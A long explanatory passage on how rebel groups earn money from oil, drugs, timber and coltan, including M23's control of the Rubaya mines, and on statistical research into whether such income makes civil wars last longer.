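Rebels who control oil ports can still find it hard to sell crude abroad. In March 2014, a militia that occupied ports in eastern Libya loaded a tanker called the *Morning Glory* with crude in defiance of the government in Tripoli. US Navy commandos boarded the ship off Cyprus within days, and the oil went back to Libya. Some rebels have set up their own national oil companies to make their sales look legal, but buyers still risk losing the cargo in court or at sea.

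Oil is easier to steal on a smaller scale. In the Niger Delta, thieves drill into pipelines, siphon crude into barges and refine it into poor-quality fuel in improvised stills. Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of eastern Syria and northern Iraq in 2014, captured whole fields and sold crude at a deep discount to independent truckers, who took on the work and danger of moving it. In October 2014 a US Treasury official, David Cohen, estimated that the group had earned about $1 million a day from oil since mid-June. This intelligence estimate is a poor basis for an annual figure because it covers only a few months and comes from a government at war with the group. Oil prices soon fell, and from late 2015 American aircraft bombed tanker trucks as well as oil installations.

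The ELN, a left-wing guerrilla group in Colombia, made money from oil without producing or stealing much of it. The group was small and weak when Occidental Petroleum found a large oilfield at Caño Limón, near the Venezuelan border, in 1983. Exporting the oil required a pipeline of nearly 800 kilometres to the Caribbean coast. The ELN kidnapped staff of Mannesmann, the German company building the pipeline, and the company paid ransoms. The money helped the group recover and recruit.

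Once the oil was flowing, guerrillas could blow a hole in the pipeline almost anywhere with a small amount of explosive. A bombing earned them nothing directly, but it made their next threat believable. If the guerrillas could cause ten shutdowns a year, each costing a company $2 million, the company would save money by paying anything under $20 million to prevent them. In practice it would pay less, because another guerrilla group might bomb the pipeline anyway. The ELN also took a share of the oil royalties that local governments received, by pressuring officials and their contractors. Nobody has a reliable total for this income, since a company that disclosed its payments would be admitting that it had funded a guerrilla army.

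The government's best defence was to guard the pipeline. From 2002 the United States spent about $99 million training and equipping Colombian troops to do this. US government auditors reported that attacks fell from 170 in 2001 to 17 in 2004. Protection on that scale makes sense for a pipeline that carries a large share of a country's exports, but few governments could afford it for every diamond-bearing riverbed.

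### Drugs

Growing coca or opium poppies takes farmland and a lot of labour but little capital. Processing uses simple equipment and chemicals that traffickers can buy or smuggle in. The finished drug is light, and in the 2010s a kilogram of cocaine cost roughly $2,000 in Colombia and more than $25,000 wholesale in the United States.

Most of this price increase compensates people for the risk of prison or murder and covers the cargoes that police seize. Little of it pays for fuel or freight. Illegality therefore keeps the price high. If the trade were legal, farming companies could grow the same crops on a large scale, and competition would push the price down. Illegality also keeps the state from openly taxing the crop, so rebels compete only with criminals and corrupt officials for the revenue.

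Growers of an illegal crop cannot go to court when a buyer cheats them or call the police when a gang robs them, so rebels can sell them protection. The rebels enforce debts, keep rival gangs out and attack the teams that the government sends to destroy crops. This protection is a real service but also partly extortion, because farmers who refuse to pay have to fear the rebels themselves. Still, farmers may well prefer the rebels to a government that sends soldiers to uproot their only profitable crop.

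In Afghanistan, the Taliban collected a traditional tithe on the poppy harvest and also charged laboratories and convoys. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2009 that opium brought the Taliban between $90 million and $160 million a year from 2005 to 2008. David Mansfield, who has interviewed Afghan poppy farmers for decades, considers such estimates too high because they are based on the assumption that the Taliban collected close to the full tithe wherever poppies grew. In his fieldwork, he often found much lower rates.

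States have tried to cut rebels' drug income by destroying crops and seizing shipments. Crop destruction hurts farmers first, and cultivation can move elsewhere. If demand stays the same, a smaller harvest also raises the price of what remains, so a rebel group that taxes by value may lose very little. Seizing shipments harms farmers less, but it can also raise prices, and it requires honest police along the whole route.

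### Timber

Timber is worth far less by weight than diamonds. At $300 a cubic metre, $1 million of logs weighs about 3,000 tonnes and fills more than 100 trucks. The trucks need roads, which are visible from the air, and the logs have to leave through a port or a land border where officials will let them through. Rebels can't export timber in quantity without the consent of a neighbouring government, unless they hold a port.

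Production is much easier. The trees are already there, and foreign logging companies will bring their own bulldozers if someone with authority over the forest sells them a concession. A rebel leader can provide that authority, at least while he controls the area.

Charles Taylor had both forests to log and routes for exporting the timber. From 1990 his National Patriotic Front of Liberia held most of the country outside the capital, Monrovia, and he ran this territory almost as a separate state. He granted concessions to foreign logging firms and charged them for the right to export. The logs left through the port of Buchanan or overland through Côte d'Ivoire, whose government was friendly to him. French companies were important buyers.

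In 1996, the US State Department estimated that Liberia's timber exports averaged $53 million a year between 1990 and 1994. This is an upper limit on Taylor's timber income, because it includes exports from areas that other factions held, and because the logging firms kept a share whose size only they and Taylor knew.

The bulk of the logs also made the trade vulnerable. West African peacekeepers captured Buchanan in 1993 and deprived Taylor of his main port. Ten years later, when he was president and rebels were fighting him, the UN Security Council banned imports of Liberian timber. Customs officers can enforce a ban on logs far more easily than a ban on diamonds, because a shipload of logs is hard to hide. The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia was similarly vulnerable because it depended on buyers in Thailand.

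The weight of the logs is much less of an obstacle, however, if the neighbours and the local army both want a share. Behalal (2026) reports in *Violence for Sale* that in eastern Congo, Congolese soldiers and most armed groups have tried to profit from illegal timber.

### Coltan and the mines at Rubaya

Eastern Congo also has coltan, the ore of tantalum, a metal used in phones and computers. Like alluvial diamonds, coltan can be dug with hand tools, but it is worth far less by weight. The best-documented recent case of rebel income from coltan is M23, a Tutsi-led rebel group backed by Rwanda. M23 began its current insurgency in 2021 and captured the mining area of Rubaya in April 2024. Banchereau (2024), in *Rebel group in Congo generates $300,000 monthly in seized mining area*, reports that the area accounts for over 15 per cent of the world's tantalum.

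The UN Group of Experts, which monitors sanctions on Congo, found that M23 controlled the trade and transport of about 120 tons of coltan a month. M23 sold permits to diggers and traders through a "ministry" it created, rather than bringing in a mining company, and it doubled diggers' wages to persuade them to stay. These findings appear in BNN Bloomberg's *Rebels plan to occupy mineral rich Congo region, UN experts warn* (2025).

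In allAfrica's *How Rwanda-Backed M23 Rebels Finance Their War in DR Congo*, traders told the news organisation The New Humanitarian how the payments work. Staff at checkpoints west of Goma, the region's largest city, weigh each load, and the trader then pays a fee per kilogram at a bank in Gisenyi, across the border in Rwanda. Traders and transporters whom M23 considers hostile have gradually lost their place in the business.

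In autumn 2024 the UN Security Council heard an estimate that M23 was earning about $300,000 a month. By the end of the year the Group of Experts had raised the estimate to at least $800,000, according to Kitco's *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025). For 120 tons, the higher figure is nearly $7 a kilogram. Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking* reports that one Rwandan company exported at least 150 tons of coltan worth $6.6 million in 2024, or about $44 a kilogram. M23 therefore seems to have taken around 15 per cent of the export value. The rest covered diggers' pay and transport or went to traders and exporters.

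An income of $800,000 a month is not enough to pay for M23's war. The group now has about 30,000 fighters, according to the 2026 UN report that EFE's *ONU* summarises, so the money comes to $27 each. M23 earns more than that in total, mainly from ordinary taxes on trucks, shops, cross-border trade and residents. Its mineral income has probably also grown since 2024. The UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) found that by late 2025 M23 controlled nearly half of the coltan and tin-ore production in the neighbouring province of South Kivu.

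M23 also has Rwandan military support that income from the Rubaya mines could not buy. *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (Associated Press, 2026) gives UN estimates that between 14,000 and 18,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo in late 2025. They had advanced equipment, including systems for jamming navigation signals. Sources inside M23, including a senior commander, confirmed to the Group of Experts that Rwandan troops managed the front lines. M23's victories are therefore poor evidence that coltan income helps rebels win battles. Coltan may still help explain why Rwanda finds the war worthwhile, and Behalal describes it as Rwanda's de facto reward. Rwanda denies profiting from Congolese minerals and says its concern is the Hutu militia across the border.

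M23 also uses force to keep production going. allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* reports that Amnesty International accused M23 fighters in September 2026 of forcing miners to dig at Rubaya, often keeping them underground for more than a week at a time. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier reports of doubled wages, because the accounts cover different periods and M23 may have used both methods.

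Coltan is worth less by weight than diamonds, so M23 needs trucks and a cooperative border to smuggle it. That should make the trade easier to stop than diamond smuggling, but only if Rwanda wants to stop it. UN investigators traced 195 tons of minerals into Rwanda in the last week of March 2025 alone, much of it moved at night. Rwanda opposed a regional inquiry into mineral smuggling that began anyway in August 2025. Congo and its allies have therefore turned their attention to buyers and processors further along the supply chain. The United States imposed sanctions on a Rwandan gold refinery in 2026. Ecofin Agency's *Global Witness Investigation Traces M23-Linked Coltan* (2026) reports that the campaign group Global Witness traced coltan from M23's mines to suppliers linked to Apple, Microsoft and Sony. In July 2026, the Group of Experts still found that M23 was smuggling minerals from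 Rubaya to Rwanda.

The table compares the five commodities. The weights use the round prices given above, with cocaine at its price in Colombia.

| Resource | What production takes | Weight worth $1 million | How rebels usually earn | How a state can cut it off | Income estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alluvial diamonds | Shovels, sieves, many diggers | 1 kg | Digging, taxing diggers, smuggling | Retake the fields, certify exports | RUF: $25–125 million a year |
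| Oil | Wells, engineers, pipelines | 2,000 tonnes | Extorting companies, theft | Guard pipelines, bomb wells and trucks | Islamic State: $1 million a day in mid-2014 |
| Drugs | Farmers, simple processing | 500 kg (cocaine) | Taxing and protecting growers and traffickers | Destroy crops, seize shipments | Taliban: $90–160 million a year, disputed |
| Timber | Chainsaws, trucks, roads | 3,000 tonnes | Selling concessions, taxing exports | Capture ports, ban imports | Liberia: $53 million a year in exports, all factions |
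| Coltan | Hand tools, many diggers | 23 tonnes | Taxing each kilogram, smuggling | Trace ore, sanction exporters | M23 at Rubaya: $0.3–0.8 million a month |

Some estimates in the last column are a rebel group's own takings and others are the value of a whole trade, so they cannot be used to tell which commodity is the most lucrative.

### Why rebels hold territory

Many rebel groups hold territory for years, even though guerrillas usually do better if they avoid fixed positions, which an army with artillery and aircraft can hit. *The Tyranny of Supply* (2024) attributes this to the rebels' need for regular supplies of food and ammunition. A successful raid might pay for a month of fighting, but a mine or a taxed harvest brings in money that a commander can plan around. On this argument, rebels will accept the danger of holding ground if it contains valuable, plentiful resources that are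 easy to extract and transport.

The study tests the idea with new data on which areas rebels controlled in sub-Saharan Africa and on the value of local resources. Rebel control could change how much an area produces, so the study, like Brunnschweiler and Bulte's, uses an instrumental variable, an outside factor that should affect the outcome only through resources. The results support the supply argument if this assumption holds.

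Causation may also run from territorial control to resource extraction. In *Insurgency and Ivory*, Felix Haass notes that rebels often leave nearby resources alone. He argues that they extract more when they are competing with the government for control of an area, because the competition puts them under financial pressure and gives them people to govern, while some territorial control gives them access to black markets. Across many conflicts, he found more extraction where rebels had moderate control. He then studied elephant poaching, a rare case in which a trade that rebels normally hide can be observed.

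The two arguments are compatible. A group might seize a valley because of its mines and then work the mines harder when the army tries to take the valley back. But if territory and resource income reinforce each other, it is hard to tell how much each contributes to a rebel group's survival.

How much territory a group needs also depends on how it earns money. A group that taxes diggers has to be at the diggings almost constantly, and one that exports timber needs the road as well as the forest. The ELN only had to reach a pipeline at night. M23 has targeted both mines and routes. Its advances appear, in Behalal's analysis, to follow minerals and trade corridors, although they also follow the deployment of Rwandan troops.

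After M23 captured Twangiza, an industrial gold mine in South Kivu, the company that ran it announced that it was suspending work. But satellite images from May to August 2025 showed a high level of activity there, so an industrial mine may be easier to loot than its need for machinery and skilled staff suggests. Holding a valuable site also carries risks, as when the Congolese air force bombed the mine twice in October.

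## Do resource-funded wars last longer? The statistical record

Findings on whether resource-funded wars last longer than others depend on how closely researchers measured what rebels earn. Studies that use a country's total resources mostly find no link to the length of its wars. Studies that look at resources in the war zone, or at the rebels' income, find that wars involving resources last about two to two and a half times as long as others.

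### Whole countries

Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, fitted hazard models to large civil wars between 1960 and 2000. A war was more likely to end when the prices of the country's raw-material exports fell. Foreign military intervention on the rebels' side also shortened wars.

The two sides in a civil war can rarely move world prices, so a long war is unlikely to have caused the price changes. It is less clear whether the rebels' income or the government's mattered. Conrad and colleagues suggest that low prices may reduce rebels' income, but low prices also cut the government's revenue, and a government short of money may be readier to settle.

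*A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War* (Ross 2006) found no significant relationship between a country's fuel or diamond production and the duration of its civil wars. Separating onshore from offshore oil, or deep-mined from alluvial diamonds, made no difference. The analysis covered the 90 wars with enough data among those on Fearon's list that were still going on in 1960 or began later. Ross used the value of production per person, because war can inflate a ratio to GDP, and averaged it over the length of each war. He also cites work by Sambanis in which the wars of major oil exporters were generally neither longer nor shorter than those of other countries. Macartan Humphreys, however, found shorter wars where oil or diamond production was high.

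A country's total resource income is a poor test of whether rebel income prolongs wars, because it combines the earnings of both sides. Angola's total, for example, includes both the government's oil and UNITA's diamonds. In Ross's analysis, the only resource measure that predicted longer wars was Fearon's record of which rebel groups relied on contraband.

### War zones

Buhaug, Gates and Lujala, in *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, started from a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning based on the strength it can bring to bear. Geography affects that strength because an army loses some of its advantage far from its bases. They found that conflicts lasted longer where rebels fought near a remote international border, and where the area of fighting contained gemstones, oil or gas. Ross reports that Buhaug and Lujala had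 already found in 2005 that the link between gemstones and long wars was larger and statistically stronger when they looked at the conflict zone instead of the whole country.

In *The Spoils of Nature*, Lujala (2010) used worldwide data on the locations of gemstones, oil and gas to check which deposits lay inside areas of fighting. Conflicts over control of the government lasted five years on average, and secessionist conflicts more than nine. Gemstones, oil or gas inside the conflict zone doubled a conflict's length. Alluvial diamonds and other gemstones prolonged conflicts, while deep-mined diamonds were only weakly related to conflict, as the lootability argument predicts.

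The same resources had no effect on duration when Lujala measured them across the whole country. If oil prolonged wars by weakening the government, it should do so wherever in the country the wells are. Lujala therefore concludes that resources prolong wars mainly through their effect on rebels.

The result for oil and gas is odder, because the fields lengthened conflicts whether or not production had begun. Rebels cannot steal oil from a field that has not been developed. They might sell rights to oil they hope to capture, known as "booty futures", but Ross's case studies suggest that such sales are rare. They might also keep fighting in the hope of owning the field after the war, but Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom found evidence incompatible with the idea that rebels fight for a postwar payoff. Whatever the explanation, part of the effect that Lujala measured probably has nothing to do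 with wartime income.

Reverse causation could still affect Lujala's measure. The deposits exist independently of the war, but whether they lie inside the war zone may depend on it, because rebels help decide where the fighting takes place and a long war has more time to spread to a deposit. Ross cites a study by Buhaug and Gates in which conflict zones with mineral deposits tended to be larger.

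### Seventeen contraband wars

Fearon's 17 contraband wars lasted longer on average than the other 111 on his list, but the size of the gap varies greatly with the method of calculation. The table gives mean lengths in years. The first row comes from Ross, who used the same list of wars, and the others from Fearon:

| Method | With contraband | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished wars counted only up to 1999 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 2.2 |
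| Fitted curve that allows for unfinished wars | 48.2 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Fitted curve that also allows for four other factors | 25.1 | 9.8 | 2.6 |

The 48.2-year figure is almost as long as the whole period Fearon studied, partly because ten of the 17 wars were unfinished. The difference in the second row is also too large because the 111 other wars include many that were short for unrelated reasons. For example, wars that grew out of coups or popular revolutions lasted only three years on average, because such attempts usually succeed or collapse quickly.

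The last row deals with this problem by comparing a war whose only special feature is contraband with a war that has none of the five features Fearon studied. The other four are an origin in a coup or revolution, a location in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union, fighting in territory separated from the rest of the country, and what he calls "sons of the soil" conflict. In a typical "sons of the soil" war, an ethnic minority in an outlying region fights migrants from the dominant group and the state that backs them. This feature tripled the expected length of a war, a larger estimated effect than that of contraband.

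The estimate for contraband is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.7 to 49.8 years, compared with 7.7 to 12.5 years for wars with none of the five features. But it is fairly stable. When Fearon added ethnic diversity, income, population, democracy and the death rate to the model, one at a time, contraband still multiplied the expected length by between 2.5 and 2.7. Ross found that the result also held when he allowed for differences between regions, and when he dropped the three longest contraband-funded wars, in Burma, Colombia and India. His coefficient of −1.044 implies that contraband lowers a war's hazard of ending by about 65 per cent.

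Fearon's method makes the result look more certain than it is. He sorted the wars by length, looked for features common among the long wars and features common among the short ones, and then tested those features on the same wars. Some patterns found this way will be accidents of the sample, and the significance tests cannot identify which ones. Fearon acknowledges the problem and writes that he should have set aside a random third or half of the cases for a separate test.

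He also had to decide which groups relied heavily on contraband. He left out the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, although writers sometimes mention drug trafficking as a source of income for both. With only 17 positive cases, such decisions can affect the result, but both wars were long, so including them would probably have strengthened it.

### Rebel income year by year

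Conrad and colleagues' later study is a partly independent check. Of the 195 conflicts in its data, 162 ended between 1990 and 2009. Its measure of rebel income comes from the Rebel Contraband Dataset, which the team helped build. That dataset covers natural resources in general, not only lootable ones.

Conflicts lasted 5.71 years on average when rebels earned money from resources, compared with 2.9 years when they did not. At every point after the conflicts began, a larger share of the resource-funded ones was still going on. But these comparisons do not account for other differences between the two groups.

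The Cox model does so for the characteristics that the researchers measured. These include the rebels' ability to mobilise fighters and procure arms, territorial control, coup attempts, foreign intervention, ethnic conflict, national income, population and democracy. The coefficient for resource income is −0.55, so the multiplier for the hazard is:

$$e^{-0.55} \approx 0.58$$

A conflict with resource-funded rebels had a hazard of ending about 42 per cent lower than a similar conflict whose rebels lacked such funding. If the hazard were otherwise a constant 0.20 a year, resource income would reduce it to about 0.115, and the average length would rise from five years to nearly nine. The standard error of 0.17 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 20 to 59 per cent for the reduction.

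This reduction is smaller than the 65 per cent implied by Ross's coefficient. Fearon's measure included only wars in which rebels relied heavily on contraband, so a larger effect would not be surprising. He also gave each war a single code for its whole length, which may exaggerate the difference, because a group that began selling diamonds in its tenth year is counted as diamond-funded from the start.

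### Smuggling and extortion

The dataset also separates smuggling from extortion. Burundian rebels, for example, smuggled coffee out of the Congo but could not gain control of the coffee industry in their own country. The broad extortion category includes forcing people to mine and hiring miners, but not one-off thefts. The diamond operations in Angola and Sierra Leone count as extortion, although rebels there often controlled the digging.

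Conrad and colleagues tested the two kinds of income separately and then together. The percentages here are calculated from their published coefficients and standard errors:

| Income in the model | Coefficient | Change in the hazard of ending | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling only | −0.61 | 46% lower | 23% to 62% lower |
| Extortion only | −0.46 | 37% lower | 3% to 59% lower |
| Smuggling, with extortion also included | −0.53 | 41% lower | 16% to 59% lower |
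| Extortion, with smuggling also included | −0.25 | 22% lower | 49% lower to 20% higher |

Extortion predicts longer conflicts when it is the only kind of income in the model. But some groups both extort and smuggle, so the estimate for extortion can reflect the effect of smuggling. When the model includes both, smuggling keeps most of its effect and extortion is no longer statistically significant. The same pattern appears when the model isolates groups that use only one method, and when it accounts for regional differences.

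Conrad and colleagues conclude that smuggling drives the relationship between resources and long conflicts. They had predicted this because smuggling, unlike a mine, can move elsewhere when the army arrives. The evidence that smuggling matters is good, but the evidence that extortion does not matter is much weaker, because the range in the last row of the table includes effects as large as the estimate for smuggling. The two coefficients also differ by only 0.28, not much more than the standard error of either one, so the data do not clearly show that smuggling has the larger effect.

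The number of resources a group exploits gives some further support to the argument about smuggling. Each additional resource a group smuggled lowered the hazard by about 31 per cent. The estimate for each additional resource it extorted was a reduction of about 15 per cent, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

Conrad and colleagues examined extortion by type of resource and found no consistent relationship with conflict duration for drugs, oil or lootable resources as a group. Extortion of minerals, however, significantly reduced the chance that a conflict would end. They treat this as an exception to a general rule, but it is an awkward one because diamonds and other minerals are central to the debate about lootable wealth, and mines are among the fixed sites where extortion should leave rebels most exposed to attack.

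The article is also inconsistent about which method was more common. In its text, rebels smuggled in 29 per cent of the yearly observations and extorted in 38 per cent, but in its data table the two figures are reversed.

### How resource-funded conflicts end

Conrad and colleagues also used the Uppsala records to test whether resource income affected how wars ended. It had no significant relationship with the chance of a peace agreement or of a total victory by one side, but it significantly reduced the chance of a fade-out. Smuggling in particular had this effect. Groups that smuggled fought longer but were no more likely to win.

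Many rebel groups never formally surrender but dwindle until they are too weak to fight. Resource income seems to prevent this. The result also counts against the idea that rich rebels usually retreat to their mines and leave the army alone, because a group that did so would be recorded as having faded out under the Uppsala rules.

The lack of a significant effect on agreements and victories is less informative. With only 162 endings divided among all the categories, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. A rough calculation suggests that there may have been one. Fade-outs made up 39 per cent of endings in Cunningham and colleagues' data on conflicts since 1945. If the share was the same after 1990, even preventing every fade-out would not lower the overall hazard by the estimated 42 per cent. Either fade-outs were more common in the later period, or the true reduction is smaller,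 or resource income makes some other endings rarer too.

### Do long wars lead rebels to contraband?

The most serious doubt about all these findings is that long wars may lead rebels to resource income. Smuggling requires buyers, routes and officials who will take bribes, and a group defeated in its first year has no time to find them. In Ross's account, insurgents began selling large quantities of contraband after four years of combat in Afghanistan, ten in Angola, eleven in Cambodia and almost twenty in Colombia.

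An invented example shows how misleading this delay can be. Suppose every war has a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, resource money has no effect on that chance, and any rebel group still fighting after ten years takes up smuggling. About 11 wars in 100 will last that long. They will continue for another five years on average, for a mean length of 15 years, while the other 89 will average 3.8 years. A researcher who classifies each war as a whole as either funded by smuggling or not will find that the smugglers' wars last about four times as long, although smuggling did nothing to prolong them.

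Fearon's data are open to this error. Short wars may also leave fewer written records, which would make researchers less likely to find evidence of small diamond or drug sales.

The timing of the wars creates a related problem. Contraband became more common as a source of funding in the 1980s and 1990s, and rebels in Angola and Cambodia turned to gemstones when the end of the Cold War deprived them of their foreign sponsors. The share of ongoing civil wars with contraband funding rose from 19 per cent in 1988 to 32 per cent in 1999. A war that began in the 1960s had to be long to reach this period. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom also found that the chances of peace were much lower in the 1980s and 1990s than before, so wars may have become harder to end at the same time for other reasons. Ross therefore does not accept that contraband has been shown to cause long wars, though he accepts that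 the correlation is robust.

Conrad and colleagues' yearly data avoid much of this problem. A group counts as having no resource income until the year it starts to earn some, and the Cox model compares conflicts of the same age. If some ten-year-old groups in the invented example took up smuggling and others did not, the model would correctly show no difference in their hazards. The data also start in 1990, which removes most of the contrast between the Cold War and the years after it.

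The correction may be incomplete, however. The longest conflict in Conrad and colleagues' data lasts about twenty years, the length of the study period, but Colombia's war was already 37 years old in 2000 by Fearon's count. Conrad and colleagues must therefore have left such wars out or counted their length from 1990. If they counted from 1990, they treated experienced insurgents as new, and some of the difference they attribute to resources could come from how long those insurgents had already been fighting.

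Even with perfect dates, the groups that take up smuggling may be those that would have lasted anyway. A group with capable leaders and a refuge across the border is likely to be good at both smuggling and survival. Conrad and colleagues offer three replies:

- Groups that last longer are more likely to engage in both smuggling and extortion. If survival explained the results, extortion should also predict long conflicts, but it does so much less reliably.
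- The models already allow for differences in the rebels' ability to mobilise fighters, procure arms and hold territory.
- The results stayed the same after propensity-score matching, a method that estimates each group's probability of smuggling from its known characteristics and then compares smugglers with non-smugglers that had similar probabilities.

The comparison with extortion is weaker than it looks because the data do not clearly separate the two effects. Survival might also help smuggling more than extortion, since a smuggling network takes time to build, while an armed group can threaten a mine at once. The other two replies help only with measured characteristics, and matching cannot make up for missing information about a group's leaders or its contacts across the border.

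Conrad and colleagues acknowledge most of this in a note. They say they would ideally have first modelled why only some rebels earn money from resources, but that this would require better data on where each group operates and which resources it could reach. They describe their results as correlational, but in the abstract and conclusion they also use causal terms, describing smuggling as making conflicts longer.

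*When Disasters Hit Civil Wars* reports that rebel groups that smuggled were more likely to survive natural disasters. This is somewhat better evidence because a group's past survival does not affect whether a natural disaster occurs. But groups choose how to earn their money, and a group adaptable enough to smuggle might have coped better with a disaster anyway.

The correlation between rebel income and long conflicts now appears in two datasets with different definitions of war, and the yearly data make it unlikely that rebels turning to contraband late in a war explains all of it. Researchers don't know how much of the correlation would remain if they could compare equally durable groups. The 42 per cent reduction is best read as an estimate of how resource-funded conflicts differ from others, not as a prediction of what would happen if a particular group lost its income.

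### Severity and relapse

Resources may also lengthen the conflicts in the Uppsala records by making them deadlier, which keeps them above the annual death threshold. Lujala (2009), in *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, found more severe fighting where the conflict zone contained gemstone mining or oil and gas production, and the most severe in secessionist conflicts in oil- and gas-producing regions. But conflicts in areas of drug cultivation were less severe than others. The threshold also cannot explain Fearon's result, because he did not use it to date the end of a war. Resource funding has a weaker link with whether fighting resumes. Rustad and Binningsbø (2012), in *A Price Worth Fighting For?*, studied conflicts from 1946 to 2006 and recorded whether resources had funded the fighting, motivated it through disputes over sharing the wealth, or otherwise aggravated it. In simple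 comparisons, conflicts with any of these links were more likely to resume. Once the model included all three links and other factors, only disputes over sharing the wealth significantly raised the risk of renewed conflict.

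## Why income can keep a war going without deciding it

In Conrad and colleagues' data, resource income is associated with longer conflicts but not clearly with more victories. Income could prolong a war by helping rebels survive, bringing the weaker side closer in strength to the stronger one, or making a peace agreement harder to trust. It could also make war more rewarding than peace, or weaken a leader's control over commanders who have found their own income. Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same war, but they lead to different expectations about how wars end, especially about whether money should help rebels win.

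### Survival

Conrad and colleagues argue that resource money mainly adds to a group's power to resist. A group with a steady income can recover from a defeat that would finish a poorer one, even if it never beats the army in open battle. Income spent this way should make government victories and fade-outs rarer.

Less obviously, it should also produce more rebel victories. Take an invented war with only two possible endings. Each year the rebels win with probability $r$ and the government wins with probability $g$, so:

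$$\text{average length} = \frac{1}{r+g} \qquad\qquad \text{chance that the rebels win} = \frac{r}{r+g}$$

In this illustration, the rebels start with a 5 per cent chance of winning each year and the government with a 20 per cent chance:

| Effect of income | $r$ | $g$ | Average length | Rebels win eventually | Rebels win within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 years | 20% | 19% |
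| Halves the government's chance only | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7 years | 33% | 27% |
| Halves both chances | 0.025 | 0.10 | 8 years | 20% | 15% |

The rebels in the second row win more often because they survive for more years in which they might win, not because they are better at attacking than before. If income prolonged wars only by keeping rebels alive, resource-funded groups should win more of their wars than other groups. For income to lengthen wars without producing more victories, it must also make rebels less likely to win in any given year, as in the third row. Those rebels have the same chance of eventual victory as rebels with no income, but they are less likely to have won within ten years.

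The available data may include too few rebel victories to distinguish the second row from the third. If rebels won as rarely as in Cunningham and colleagues' data, only about 26 of the 162 endings that Conrad and colleagues studied were rebel victories. The clearest result in Conrad and colleagues' data, that groups with resource income are less likely to fade out, is consistent with both rows.

What rebels buy with the money should affect their chance of winning. Balcells and Kalyvas found that conventional wars, which rebels win more often than guerrilla wars, are also the deadliest on the battlefield. A leader who spends diamond money on artillery and open battle therefore has a better chance of victory but risks losing the army. Spending the same money on bribes and hideouts is safer but does little to help the rebels take the capital.

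The government's chance of winning also depends on how hard it tries. Fearon suggests that some rebellions last for decades because they are so small and remote that the government would gain too little from destroying them to justify the effort. In his data, wars with death rates near the top of the range lasted about 8 years on average, and those near the bottom lasted about 15. This difference disappeared when he accounted for other features of the wars, mainly because "sons of the soil" conflicts tend to be both long and small. Resource income may add little to a small, remote group's chance of survival, since the army was not trying hard to destroy it anyway.

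### The balance between the two sides

The effect of income could also depend on who receives it, lengthening a war when it goes to the weaker side and shortening it when it goes to the stronger side. If rebels with a tenth of the army's strength double in size, they become harder to crush but still cannot take the capital, so the war lasts longer. If rebels who match the army double in size, they may win quickly.

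Michael Ross considered this argument in *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?* (2004), which looked for links between resources and war in thirteen recent conflicts, including those in Angola, Cambodia, Colombia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Sudan. He chose wars in which resources were most likely to have played a part, so the sample cannot show how common any link is among all civil wars. But an explanation that fails even in these wars is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

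Ross listed seven hypotheses about how resources might affect the start, length or intensity of a war, and worked out what evidence each should leave. The evidence did not support two of the most popular explanations, that rebels fund the start of a war by looting resources and that resource extraction causes the grievances that lead to war. He found that oil, other minerals and drugs contributed to conflict, but legal farm products did not. Hinkkainen Elliott and Kreutz (2019), in *Natural resource wars in the shadow of the future*, quote his finding that in nine of the wars the two sides fought over resource sites, such as gem fields and pipelines. In eight of those nine, they also cooperated at times in exploiting the same resources.

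These case studies show the order of events better than regressions do. If rebels began looting resources only after a war had started, the looting cannot have paid for the start of the war, though it may have paid for its continuation. The case studies are worse than regressions at measuring how much longer the money made a war last, because nobody can observe the same war without the money.

The balance argument predicts that the effect of income depends on how strong the rebels already are. This is difficult to test with oil or minerals because the government often earns money from the same resource. Piracy is a better test because rebels are much more likely than governments to profit from it. *Fueling rebellion*, a study by Brandon Prins, Anup Phayal and Ursula Daxecker, found that piracy shortened wars when weaker groups used it and prolonged them when stronger groups did, which is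 the opposite of the predicted pattern.

*Maritime Crime in Civil Conflict* (Prins and Daxecker 2018) suggests that strong rebels keep fighting to avoid losing the income. Such groups could probably force the government to negotiate, so if their wars are long, they may have chosen to prolong them. This does not explain why piracy is associated with shorter wars among weak groups. Weak groups may turn to piracy only when their other income has run out, in which case it would be a sign of approaching defeat. Piracy may also attract enemies that a weak group cannot handle. Pirate attacks in the greater Gulf of Aden fell from 152 in 2011 to none in 2015, after foreign navies began patrolling the area and shipping companies hired armed guards.

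The piracy result is a reason to doubt the simple version of the balance argument, but not enough to overturn it. Piracy is not a natural resource, and robbing ships takes skills that digging for diamonds does not. The project's databases record pirate attacks, not payments to rebels. Prins and Daxecker also report that more piracy led to more intense fighting in coastal African and Southeast Asian countries from 1993 to 2010. The more intense fighting alone could have kept some of the wars above the annual death threshold for longer.

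Fearon has a more basic objection to the idea of balance. Coup plotters and rural guerrillas might each have one chance of winning for every four that the government has, yet a coup is over within days and a guerrilla war can last for decades. The first and third rows of the table above also have the same ratio, although one war lasts twice as long as the other. The ratio determines who is likely to win, while the war's length depends on the chance that either side wins in a given year. Funding the weaker side can change both the ratio and the length of the war.

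Both sides in Sudan's civil war earn money from gold. The war began in April 2023 between the regular army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that had been part of the state. The RSF gets gold from Darfur in the west, while the army-controlled government gets its gold income from mines in the north and east. Small-scale miners dig most of the country's gold, so it is lootable. The price of gold rose from about $2,000 an ounce when the war began to about $4,000 in October 2025. If each side sold as much gold as before, the higher price doubled both sides' gold income without giving either an advantage over the other.

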